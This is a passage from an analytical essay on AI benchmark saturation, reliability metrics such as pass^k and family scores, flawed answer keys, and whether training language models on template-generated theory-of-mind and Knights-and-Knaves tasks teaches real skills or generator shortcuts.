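The formula does not measure how close scores are to the maximum possible score. The study uses the highest observed score as the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench has the highest index in the table although its top models score only about 79%, which the study describes as stagnation rather than a finished task.

A plateau like this can come from errors in the test or its grading. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. On three that draw on published exercises, the physicists examined 152 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt, and attributed only four of these failures to the model. One grading program gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6*P*/18.

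After the experts repaired 29 problems and dropped one from CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed-matter theory, GPT-5.6-Sol's average rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Its average on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam also rose, from 47.3% to 78.7%, but only because the audit left fewer questions. The model averaged about 96 correct answers out of 202 before the audit and 91 out of 116 afterwards. The auditors also looked only at questions that this model had failed every time, so any flawed questions it had answered "correctly" stayed in.

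Still, the audit shows how bad questions hide differences between models. A question that every model fails because the answer key is wrong still counts in the total, so it shrinks the gap in their scores. On the smaller set, the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 6 to 11 points, although the experts had not used either model's failures to choose which questions to check.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, offers a more general account of low ceilings. If *X* is the prompt and *Y* the right output, the task's reliability ceiling is

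*I*(*X*; *Y*) / *H*(*Y*)

This is the same ratio as in the audit for wording cues, but computed for the whole prompt instead of one surface feature. It is 1 when the prompt fully determines the output. Majumdar splits any shortfall from 1 into a resolvable gap, which more information could close, and a subjective gap, which remains because the right answer depends on taste or opinion. The physicists closed a resolvable gap whenever they added an assumption that a problem had left out.

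Majumdar's ceiling is normally 1 for a templated item, because the item's text states everything needed to work out the answer. If scores level off at 79%, either the models are falling short or the generator has a fault. Suppose a faulty Nora template mentions a drawer and a bag but omits which of them held the coin when she left. With ten equally likely containers, *H*(*Y*) is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and the prompt leaves one bit unresolved, so the ceiling is 2.32 / 3.32, or about 0.70. This can't be read as a maximum score, because the ceiling measures missing information. A model would have to guess between the two containers, so it could not score above 50%.

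Majumdar also refines the saturation index by comparing it with the top score on each benchmark. All the mathematics benchmarks with a high index had near-perfect top scores. Most of the seven writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, yet all but one had a high index, which Majumdar takes as a sign of a subjective gap. The index is weak evidence for that explanation, though the explanation is plausible. Writing scores are usually averages of graded ratings, which tend to vary less than right-or-wrong marks with the same average. When they do, the formula overstates the noise and raises the index. Reporting the top score next to the index is still useful because it distinguishes MATH-500 from LiveBench.

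### What sixty benchmarks show about templates

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* applies the index to 60 text benchmarks, most chosen because leading developers use them. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of them and at least 0.9 for 14 of those. Many of the scores come from models released in 2025, so the number of saturated benchmarks is probably higher now.

In a regression on all the benchmarks' properties, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those older than five, though this trend was not significant on its own. The researchers suggest that older benchmarks saturate because developers keep optimising their models against the same fixed tests. A simpler explanation is that older tests are easier, because their designers wrote them to challenge weaker models.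 Vendrow and colleagues describe how mathematics and science benchmarks progressed from primary-school to graduate level as models improved. The saturation study's results are consistent with both explanations, and both could be true.

The effect of test size is partly built into the index because its formula includes the number of items. If a benchmark had a hundred times as many items and the same scores, *R*² would be ten times as large and an index of 0.9 would fall to 0.35. Larger tests can detect smaller differences, but the regression is not independent evidence of this.

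The researchers expected templated benchmarks to saturate faster, because models can learn the regularities in repeated patterns. They found no significant difference between 14 templated benchmarks and 46 others (*p* = 0.10), and no reliable effect of templating in the regression. But 14 templated benchmarks are too few to rule out an effect. With about half of all benchmarks saturated, the two groups' saturation rates would have to differ by about 30 percentage points to reach significance, so the test would usually miss a true difference of 20 points.

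Annotators recorded whether a benchmark's prompts repeat a fixed wording, such as "What is the capital of …?", which a person could have written as easily as a program, so the category also differs from the one that matters here. The 60 benchmarks don't include bAbI, Hi-ToM, GSM-Symbolic or NoLiMa. The result therefore provides only a weak reason to doubt that repeated wording alone speeds up saturation, and very little evidence about generators with a fixed plot.

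The evidence on private test sets is even weaker. The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between 56 public benchmarks and 4 private ones, and concluded that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation. But four private benchmarks are too few to give that conclusion much support. Even if secrecy had no effect, there would be about a 6% chance of finding none of the four saturated. The conclusion may still be right, since a model can learn the general form of a test without seeing its questions.

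### When a full score means mastery

Saturation can also be a good sign. If a test is valid and measures a clearly defined skill, top models may converge near its ceiling because they have mastered the task, according to the study. For example, there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a generator can ask for every sum. A model that reliably gets them all right can add two-digit numbers, and there is no reason to make the test harder except to measure something else.

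Some evidence suggests that high scores often reflect a stable ability. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, found that open models answer more consistently across rewordings and other small changes as their accuracy rises. They suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately. That suggestion is too strong for templated tests, where a shortcut such as the "think" rule can also keep working after rewording.

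The mastery reading holds only if the top scores are near the true maximum and someone has checked that the remaining errors come from the test. By 2025, many people assumed this about GSM8K and similar benchmarks. But when Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up their fifteen samples, on most of them no model got every question right, so some errors blamed on the test were real model failures. The score must also come from the skill rather than from memory or a shortcut. Top scores on MATH-500 are 98% to 99%, but the saturation study lists contamination as a known problem with it, so those scores alone don't establish mastery of competition mathematics.

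The items must also cover the skill, and having many items doesn't guarantee that. The 8,100 sums include every pair of two-digit numbers, but Nora never stays in any of the 1,368,000 stories about her.

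## Failures that a near-perfect average hides

Two models can both score 97% and fail in different ways. One always gets the same 3% of questions wrong, while the other gets any given question wrong about once in 33 attempts. Users can learn what not to ask the first model, but they have to check everything the second one produces. The average is the same for both, so some researchers ask each question several times and count how many questions a model answers correctly on every attempt.

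### Repeated attempts and families of variants

Suppose a model has a chance *p* of getting an item right, and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

and the chance that all *k* succeed is

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

Pass@k suits tasks like programming, where automatic tests can pick out a working solution from several candidates. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for jobs like customer service, where an agent has to succeed every time.

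In practice *p* is unknown, so researchers run *n* attempts, count the *c* successes, and estimate

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). A model that is right on five of six attempts gets 5/15, or 33%, for pass^4. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power gives 48%, and Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that this simpler estimate is too high on average.

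They also warn against applying the formula to a benchmark's overall average. In one example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three-quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. Squaring the average gives 12%, but the chance of succeeding twice on the same task is 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.64, or 19%. Whenever some tasks are harder than others, raising the average to a power underestimates the chance of repeated success. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of attempts at the retail tasks in τ-bench. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed all eight attempts at a task only 2% of the time, but Yao and colleagues measured about 25%.

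Models with nearly the same average can differ greatly on pass^k, the chance of passing all k attempts at a task. On the auditing tasks of *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each passed 28% or 29% of single attempts. The chance of passing all eight attempts was 0% for Kimi K3, 16% for GLM-5.2 and 18% for Gemini.

A model may also give the same answer every time to one wording and a different answer to another. According to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a system can be robust to paraphrase and still inconsistent on identical questions, or the reverse. Family metrics account for inconsistency across variants by giving credit only if the model solves every variant of an item. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (2024) uses the share of problems that a model solves both in the original form and in *k* generated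 versions. For *DynaMath* (2024), Zou, Guo and colleagues wrote 501 programs that generate illustrated mathematics questions and drew ten variants from each. For every model they tested, the share of programs with all ten variants answered correctly was close to half the average accuracy or lower. One could score the GSM-Symbolic variants in the same way.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combined repeated attempts with variants, using questions most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The same measurements apply because the questions, though not produced by a generator, are grouped in families of close variants.

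The Google researchers first wrote "seed" questions that each test one basic ability. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. They then made four variants of each seed by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the picture, and again kept only variants that some model had failed. This produced 315 families of five questions.

Four people tried each seed using only pen and paper or a plain notepad. The researchers discarded a family if fewer than three of them solved its seed, which removed 64 families. An audit for ambiguous questions, wrong answers and unfaithful variants removed another 115 families. The researchers then dropped one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four questions each, or 544 questions in total.

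Eighteen models answered every question six times. The family scores multiply the results for a family's four questions:

family pass^4 = product of the four values of pass^4

family pass@4 = 1 − product of the four values of (1 − pass@4)

Family pass^4 is the chance that all sixteen attempts at a family of questions succeed, with four attempts per question. Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the sixteen succeeds.

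The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts and 100% on family pass@4, but they averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4. Some of the results (in %):

| Model | One attempt | All 16 attempts | All 16, mathematics and algorithms | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 96.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 97.5 | 77.3 |
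| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 92.5 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 97.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 | 46.5 | 4.1 |

The top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on family pass^4 for the 57 families that use only text, but between 64% and 89% for the 79 families with images. About 73% of all wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where something is. Extra reasoning hardly helped with these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and algorithms, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

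A smaller group of errors, 8% of wrong answers, is more relevant to templated text benchmarks. In these, the model missed the detail that the researchers had changed, and either solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

The stricter score can also separate models that the average can't. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 2.2 points on single attempts. If the two models' errors are treated as independent, the 95% margin on that lead is about 2.3 points, so the lead could be due to chance. On family pass^4, the lead is 11.9 points, which exceeds the margin of about 7.7 even though that margin is wider because there are only 136 families.

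### Where the failures fall

An average of 97% leaves a lot open. If each of a model's failures fell in a different family, it would fail 16 × 3% = 48% of families at least once, and only 52% would be free of errors. If the failures all fell in the same few families, 97% would be free of errors. Independent failures would give

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61

or 61%. The observed 85.8% is much higher, so the failures must cluster. The obvious guess is that they cluster in a few families that test something the model can't do, but the published scores point mostly to single questions. In this table (in %), the second column assumes that all sixteen attempts are independent. The third uses each model's actual pass^4 on single questions, and assumes only that the four questions in a family are independent of one another:

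| Model | 16 independent attempts | 4 independent questions | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.1 | 90.4 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 64.5 | 84.2 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59.4 | 83.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4 | 81.1 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 48.7 | 77.4 | 80.5 |

On average, repeated failure on the same question accounts for about 23 of the 25 points between the independent figure and the observed one. Clustering within families adds only two or three points. Kelly and colleagues found the same pattern by counting failures. Among the top twelve models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had exactly one question that the model failed, and it solved the other three on all six attempts.

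Different models often fail the same question. In one family of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three together produced 11. A wrong answer key would also cause this pattern, and the key was wrong for many of the physics problems that GPT-5.6-Sol seemed to fail. But the spatial question had passed a manual check, and when another model reviewed the failures, it judged only about 3% of the wrong answers possibly right. That is about 170 answers, as many as one or two bad questions would produce if all 18 models were marked wrong on every attempt.

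A model gets full credit on family pass@4 even if it always solves one question in a family and never solves the other three. Leading models solve nearly every family at least once, but Kelly and colleagues are too generous in concluding from this that the models' failures are rarely due to a lack of ability. GPT-6.2 Astra gave 73 wrong answers in 3,264 attempts, about as many as it would give by failing a dozen questions six times each. Its pass@4 on single questions is 97.9% and its pass^4 is 97.5%, so trying again almost never helps. The model is very consistent, but it can't answer about a dozen of the questions. Weaker models are better described as unreliable. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on family pass^4 comes from questions that a model never solved and half from questions that it solved only sometimes.

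The researchers included each seed and variant because some model had failed it. When they trimmed each family to four, they dropped the variant the audit had flagged or, if there was none, the one models found easiest. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a model fails on everyday requests. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so nobody wrote the questions to trip up those models, though they may share weaknesses with their predecessors. The final selection was less independent of the tested models, because the researchers also used some of their answers in the audit and in choosing which variants to drop.

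It is also unclear how well people would do. Single raters answered 90.8% of the final seeds correctly, which is below the top models' average, and removing seeds that people found hard raised that figure. All four raters were right on 86 of the 136 seeds, or 63%. The top five models answered the same question correctly in all four attempts between 93.8% and 97.5% of the time. The comparison is loose, because four people differ more than four runs of one model, and nobody gave people the variants. Leading models fail on some questions that most people find easy, and a score of 97% doesn't identify those questions. But the benchmark doesn't show that these models are less reliable than a person working without tools.

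### Does consistency come with accuracy?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that researchers have little need to measure consistency separately, because models become consistent once they master a task. They gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six datasets in 24 configurations, which varied in wording, number of worked examples, random noise in the prompt and sampling temperature. A question counted as consistent only if the model gave the same answer in all 24. Across the models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency.

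The effect is large on easy datasets. On IMDB, where models classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, accuracy was 95% to 97% and consistency was 81% to 94%. The researchers compare this consistency with a baseline of 33% to 54%, the level expected if a model with the same accuracy were equally likely to fail on every question. As with 0.97¹⁶, any model that fails more often on some questions than on others will beat this baseline, so beating it is less impressive than it looks.

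The 92.4% also mostly reflects the difference between easy and hard datasets. Average accuracy ranges from 45% on GPQA to 97% on IMDB, and differences between datasets account for nearly nine-tenths of the variation in accuracy. Models are more consistent on film reviews than on graduate-level science, but knowing this doesn't help much in choosing between two models that both do well on film reviews.

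In the study, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b both scored about 94% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, with accuracies one point apart. But the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%. With 100 questions, chance could explain a difference of about 13 points, but not 22. The smaller model can be that inconsistent and still score 94% because a single odd answer among 24 makes a question inconsistent.

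Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take the opposite position. They ran 15 models five times on each task of two agent benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years, despite large gains in accuracy. They accept that a model with perfect accuracy is also perfectly consistent, but consider this irrelevant in practice because current agents are far from perfect. Their evidence doesn't settle the dispute, because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' claim concerns tasks that models have already mastered.

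Humanity's First Exam is a good test of whether a high average hides failures, because its top scores are close to the ceiling. Ranking the 18 models by single-attempt accuracy instead of family pass^4 would swap only two neighbouring pairs, so accuracy is an excellent guide to which models are more consistent, but it is a poor measure of how consistent each one is. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, scores 95.6% on single attempts but 80.5% when all sixteen attempts must be correct.

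When scores are further from the ceiling, even the ranking of models can change between single and repeated attempts. On the business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts (58.3%) but second on succeeding in all twenty attempts (46.9%). Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once but scored only 17.6% on succeeding in all twenty. Both twenty-attempt figures are probably somewhat high, because the benchmark uses the simpler estimate, which gives a task with 19 successes in twenty attempts a score of 36%.

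Ashury-Tahan and colleagues are right about the limit, but a model has to be very close to it. Average accuracy must be at least 99.94% to guarantee that at least 99% of families are free of errors over sixteen attempts, however the failures are distributed. Below that average, finding out whether a model meets the 99% threshold requires running the repeated attempts.

### Consistency without the skill

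The study of 24 configurations defines consistency as agreement among a model's answers, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as fully consistent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also report results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, which measures robustness by how little a model's score on a question varies. On its financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models, at 4%, and the highest robustness, at 63%. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) likewise reports that some models gave very stable answers to paraphrased questions but often had low accuracy.

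Pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only correct answers, but it doesn't distinguish a skill from a shortcut. The rule that looks for the word "think" in the Nora stories scores 100% on pass^k and family pass^k for any *k*. The cruder rule, "name the first container", fails the same 10% of questions every time, so its pass^k stays at 90% for any *k*. A simple rule without randomness gives the same answer on every attempt, while a model that reasons its way to each answer has more opportunities to make a mistake.

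Some researchers have nevertheless treated consistency as proof of reasoning. *UGMathBench* (2025), a set of undergraduate mathematics problems in randomised versions, compares a model's average accuracy with the share of problems it solves in every version, and treats a gap of zero as a sign of "true reasoning". Both rules for the Nora stories would have a gap of zero if each family contained only one kind of question.

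A low pass^k is more informative than a high one. It shows that the model doesn't reliably carry out whatever procedure it uses on these items, which counts against a claim of mastery. A high pass^k shows that the procedure works on everything the generator produces, but not whether it works on items the generator leaves out.

One DynaMath question shows the graph of |*x* − *a*|, a V shape with its corner at *x* = *a*, and asks whether the function is differentiable at *x* = 0. It is differentiable there unless the corner is at zero. Zou and colleagues found that GPT-4o kept placing the corner at zero after the graph had shifted. It got seven of eight further shifted versions wrong, and on one version it repeated its wrong answer 90% of the time. The program exposed the mistake only because it moved the corner. If it had varied only the colour of the line and the scale of the axes, GPT-4o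 could have answered every version correctly on every attempt without locating the corner.

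## Training on template-generated tasks: what is learned and what carries over

The program that exposed GPT-4o's mistake about the corner of the graph can draw thousands more graphs and label each one correctly, so a developer could train a model on them until the mistake disappears. Any generator can supply unlimited labelled items in this way, and the developer can make them harder as the model improves.

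Adjustable difficulty is especially useful for RLVR. In a common version, the model attempts each item several times, and training reinforces the attempts that earn more than the group's average reward. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the item. Jeddi, Karaimer and colleagues (2025), in *PuzzleCraft*, therefore weight items partly by

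*d*(1 − *d*)

where *d* is the group's average reward. The weight is highest when half the attempts succeed, and a generator can keep supplying items near that point.

A model trained on template-generated tasks can learn the generator's patterns instead of the intended skill. Its score on new items from the same generator will rise either way, so determining which it learned requires other tests.

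### Small doses as a diagnosis

Before large language models, researchers trained models on small numbers of test-like items to find out why the models had failed. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) starts with a model that does well on an original dataset but badly on a challenge dataset, which targets a suspected weakness. It trains the model on a few challenge items until accuracy on the original development data has not improved for five passes, then tests the model on both datasets.

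| Result of the small dose | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Challenge score catches up, original score holds | The original training data lacked variety |
| Challenge score stays low, original score holds | The model has a weakness that some exposure doesn't fix |
| Original score falls | The two datasets conflict, for example because their answers have different proportions |

The bottom row shows a common result. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) took models that judge claims about tables and trained them on 100 to 300 altered examples. The models improved on altered items but got worse on the original tests.

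The top row is hardest to interpret when a template produced the challenge items. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) discusses the suspicion that training on a small number of challenge examples may overfit a model to the challenge set's quirks. If the items share a shortcut, a few hundred examples may be enough to learn it, and the result will look the same as if training had filled a gap in the data. The theory-of-mind experiments show how misleading this can be.

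### Theory-of-mind stories

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, used Hi-ToM's generator to write 2,000 training questions, none above the third order, and added 1,200 from ExploreToM. They trained five small Qwen2.5 models on this mixture, once with SFT on the bare answers and once with RLVR. Some of the results (in %):

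| Model | Fourth-order questions: untrained | RLVR | SFT | ToMi: untrained | RLVR | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 23.8 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 29.4 | 54.3 | 77.8 |
| 3 billion | 27.5 | 88.2 | 92.7 | 47.8 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| 7 billion | 28.8 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 54.7 | 74.0 | 80.9 |

GPT-4o scored 46.2% on the same fourth-order questions, far below the trained model, which has only half a billion parameters. The gains also carried over to ToMi, which was not in the training data. But ToMi is very similar to Hi-ToM. Its stories use the same stock sentences, in which people enter rooms, move things and leave.

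Training improved the answers but not the written reasoning. After RLVR, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses on Hi-ToM were 88.4% shorter, while its accuracy rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse" and found it in all the models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. Jeddi and colleagues describe a related problem in models trained on picture puzzles, where rewards kept rising while the reasoning supported the final answer less often.

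The larger models kept writing full explanations, and Lu and colleagues tested whether these were useful. They gave one 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on fourth-order questions to GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy rose from 30.5% to 91.8%. It still scored 77.3% when they deleted the concluding sentence. The explanations contained useful information, but this doesn't show that the model reasoned about nested beliefs. A plain record of where the object was when each person left would help GPT-4o-mini just as much, because the answer is the object's location when the first of the named people left.

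Lu and colleagues suspected that the templates contained exploitable patterns, because SFT on bare answers worked about as well as RLVR. But SFT also reduced the models' GSM8K scores almost to zero, while RLVR left them unchanged. SFT had probably taught the models to answer immediately, which works badly on word problems that take several steps.

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) tested whether the skill carried over beyond the training templates. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RLVR on each combination of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM, using 900 examples from each dataset. After training on Hi-ToM questions of the first three orders, the model's accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 34.2% to 94.2%, but its accuracy on first-order questions was only 73.3%.

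They also trained models on a single order at a time. Training on fourth-order questions alone cut first-order accuracy almost in half. Both results make sense if the model learned roughly where in the story to look and paid little attention to the question. Consider a rule that ignores the question and always names the place where the object was when the first person left the room. The table compares its expected score with the models' accuracy (in %):

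| Question | Untrained | Trained on orders 1 to 3 | Trained on order 4 only | Rule that ignores the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 65.8 | 73.3 | 35.0 | 39 |
| Second order | 48.3 | 77.5 | 52.5 | 61 |
| Third order | 29.2 | 86.7 | 73.3 | 78 |
| Fourth order | 34.2 | 94.2 | 85.8 | 90 |

The last column is a calculation for a simple scene with five people, in which each question names people at random. Four names include the first person to leave 80% of the time, and one name does so only 20% of the time. The rule can also be right by luck, if nobody moved the object between the first departure and the one that matters. In an example story that Lu and colleagues print, people move the object on 6 of their 12 turns, so suppose that each person moves it half the time and never back to an earlier place. For fourth-order questions, the rule then scores

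4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2 = 0.9

The model trained on fourth-order questions scores a few points below the rule at every order, with almost the same slope. This match is suggestive but not conclusive, because many Hi-ToM stories have several scenes and Sarangi and Salam did not test for this rule. Still, the rule could explain why the supposedly hardest questions became the easiest, since the answer depends less on who the named people are when a question names more of them.

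Outside the training sets, almost nothing improved. On OpenToM, which none of the models had trained on, the seven training mixtures gave scores between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model reasoning step by step. With about 600 questions, each score has a standard error of two points, so these differences mean little. Gains also failed to carry over to a new type of question about familiar material. Training on FANToM's yes-or-no questions raised accuracy on them from 27.0% to 91.5%, but accuracy at listing everyone who knew a fact from the same kind of conversation went from 43.0% to 40.9%.

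Zhong and colleagues found that training on one benchmark can also make a model worse on another. They trained two models on ExploreToM, which their audit had flagged for shortcuts, and tested them on Hi-ToM. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 62.0% to between 94% and 96% on ExploreToM, depending on the training method, but fell from 43.6% to about 35% on Hi-ToM. The 3-billion-parameter model ended up just as good on ExploreToM and also got worse on Hi-ToM. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra capacity doesn't help when there is only a simple rule to learn.

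The drop in Hi-ToM scores has been interpreted as damage to the model's ability to generalise, but it could also arise because ExploreToM and Hi-ToM reward different shortcuts. On ExploreToM's container questions, naming the last container is usually right, whereas Hi-ToM's answers lie earlier in the story. A model that had learned to favour the end of the story would do badly on Hi-ToM without losing any understanding of beliefs. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

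### Training without a known shortcut

Zhong and colleagues then trained the same 7-billion model on OpenToM, one of the four datasets that had passed their audit. This time the method of training made a clear difference (accuracy in %):

| Training on OpenToM | OpenToM | OpenToM, rewritten | ToMATO | ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 46.0 | 67.5 | 62.0 |
| SFT on answers | 83.1 | 66.0 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
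| RLVR with written reasoning | 89.1 | 81.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 |

RLVR's advantage on OpenToM came from second-order questions, where it scored 87.7% against 77.3% for SFT. On first-order questions the two methods tied at 95%. Training only on first-order questions still raised second-order accuracy from 45.7% to 74.3% with RLVR and to 65.3% with SFT. This looks much more like evidence of a skill than the Hi-ToM results do, because accuracy remained higher on first-order questions than on second-order ones.

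For the rewritten stories, GPT-5 made a small edit that reversed the answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike". If a model gets a share *a* of the originals right and a share *b* of the rewrites, the share of pairs in which it gets both right must lie between

*a* + *b* − 1 and the smaller of *a* and *b*

This range is 49% to 66% for SFT and 70% to 81% for RLVR. The ranges don't overlap, so the RLVR model must have followed the decisive detail more often.

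The evidence for transfer to other datasets is weaker. RLVR's nine-point gain on ExploreToM is hard to interpret because that dataset has known shortcuts. The gain on ToMATO, which had passed the audit, is only 2.9 points. SFT had a clearer effect there, lowering the model's score by more than ten points on a related test.

The experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning teaches skills and SFT teaches shortcuts, because the SFT models were trained only on answers, while the RLVR models wrote out their reasoning. When Zhong and colleagues used RLVR without written reasoning, accuracy on OpenToM was 78.7%, lower than with SFT. They did not try SFT on worked solutions, which would have been the fairest comparison.

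### Knights and Knaves: memorising and learning together

Logic puzzles provide the best evidence that training on generated tasks can teach a model more than the generator's quirks. In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In an example from *Logic-RL* (2025), Zoey says Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave whose statement was true, which is impossible. Zoey is therefore a knave and Oliver a knight.

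A puzzle with *n* people has 2ⁿ possible answers, so a random guess at an eight-person puzzle is right once in 256 attempts on average. Guessing succeeds much less often than in a story with two containers, although this doesn't rule out shortcuts based on subtler cues.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, trained Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on these puzzles and measured memorisation at the same time. They first check which puzzles a model solves, then change one statement, or part of one, so that the puzzle has a different solution. The memorisation score is

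(puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the change) / all puzzles

The memorisation score, which is the share of puzzles a model solves in their original form but not when they are altered, reached about 50% on the eight-person training puzzles. The models were relying heavily on memory, yet they also kept getting better at puzzles they had never seen. Memorisation can rise at the same time as the share of puzzles a model solves in altered form. For example, a model might solve 40% of its training puzzles early in training, and a quarter of those when they are altered. Its memorisation score is then 30%, and it reliably solves 10% of the puzzles. If it later solves all of the training puzzles, and half of them when they are altered, both figures rise to 50%.

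Models could learn to solve new puzzles without worked solutions, although worked solutions helped. After training on only the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. Training on puzzles of one size usually improved accuracy on other sizes too. Xie and colleagues also found that the trained Llama's internal activations distinguished true from false statements about a puzzle much better than the untrained model's did.

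In another of their experiments, which is harder to interpret, Llama-3-8B improved even when every training answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that the model learned from the roles that the wrong answers still got right. But their method reversed the roles of a random number of people, from one to all of them, so in a five-person puzzle an average of only two roles were right. Some of the improvement could instead come from learning how to present an answer. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when all the training answers were wrong, but it did when no more than half were.

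All of these tests used the same generator. In one variation, which defined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers, accuracy fell almost to zero. The reasoning required is identical, but the models apparently kept to the usual meanings. Good results on puzzles of a different size therefore show that a model has learned something general about Knights and Knaves, but it may not have learned to reason logically in general.

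### From puzzles to mathematics

*Logic-RL* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Knights and Knaves puzzles with RLVR, rewarding only the format and the final answer. According to Lu and colleagues, the model learned to reflect on and check its answers, and the improvement carried over to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The puzzles contain no arithmetic, so a shortcut learned from the puzzle generator could not have directly produced the AIME answers.

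Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, consider this evidence incomplete because it is mainly pass@1 scores. A model's pass@1 can rise because it solves new problems or because it more often finds solutions it could already reach with enough attempts. They therefore measured pass@32 on harder mathematics.

They started from OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an open model with no earlier reinforcement learning, and trained it on four kinds of grid puzzle. It began with SFT on solutions by DeepSeek Reasoner, a stronger model, keeping only the solutions that a program had checked. It then continued with one of two versions of RLVR. The results on mathematics (in %):

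| Training | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 34.0 |
| SFT on puzzle solutions | 2.7 | 23.0 | 27.0 | 73.1 |
| SFT, then ordinary RLVR | 2.8 | 29.0 | 29.6 | 75.4 |
| SFT, then RLVR with a novelty bonus | 3.2 | 36.0 | 28.5 | 76.7 |

OlymMATH-Hard has 100 olympiad-level problems. The rise from 16 to 36 solved problems is too large to be chance, however much the two sets of solved problems overlap. The steps in between are less certain. Both versions of RLVR solved the same 20 problems, while another 16 were solved only by the novelty version and 9 only by the ordinary version. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 23% of the time.

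The rise means that the model could occasionally solve a wider range of problems. It was still not good at olympiad mathematics, since a single attempt succeeded only 3.2% of the time.

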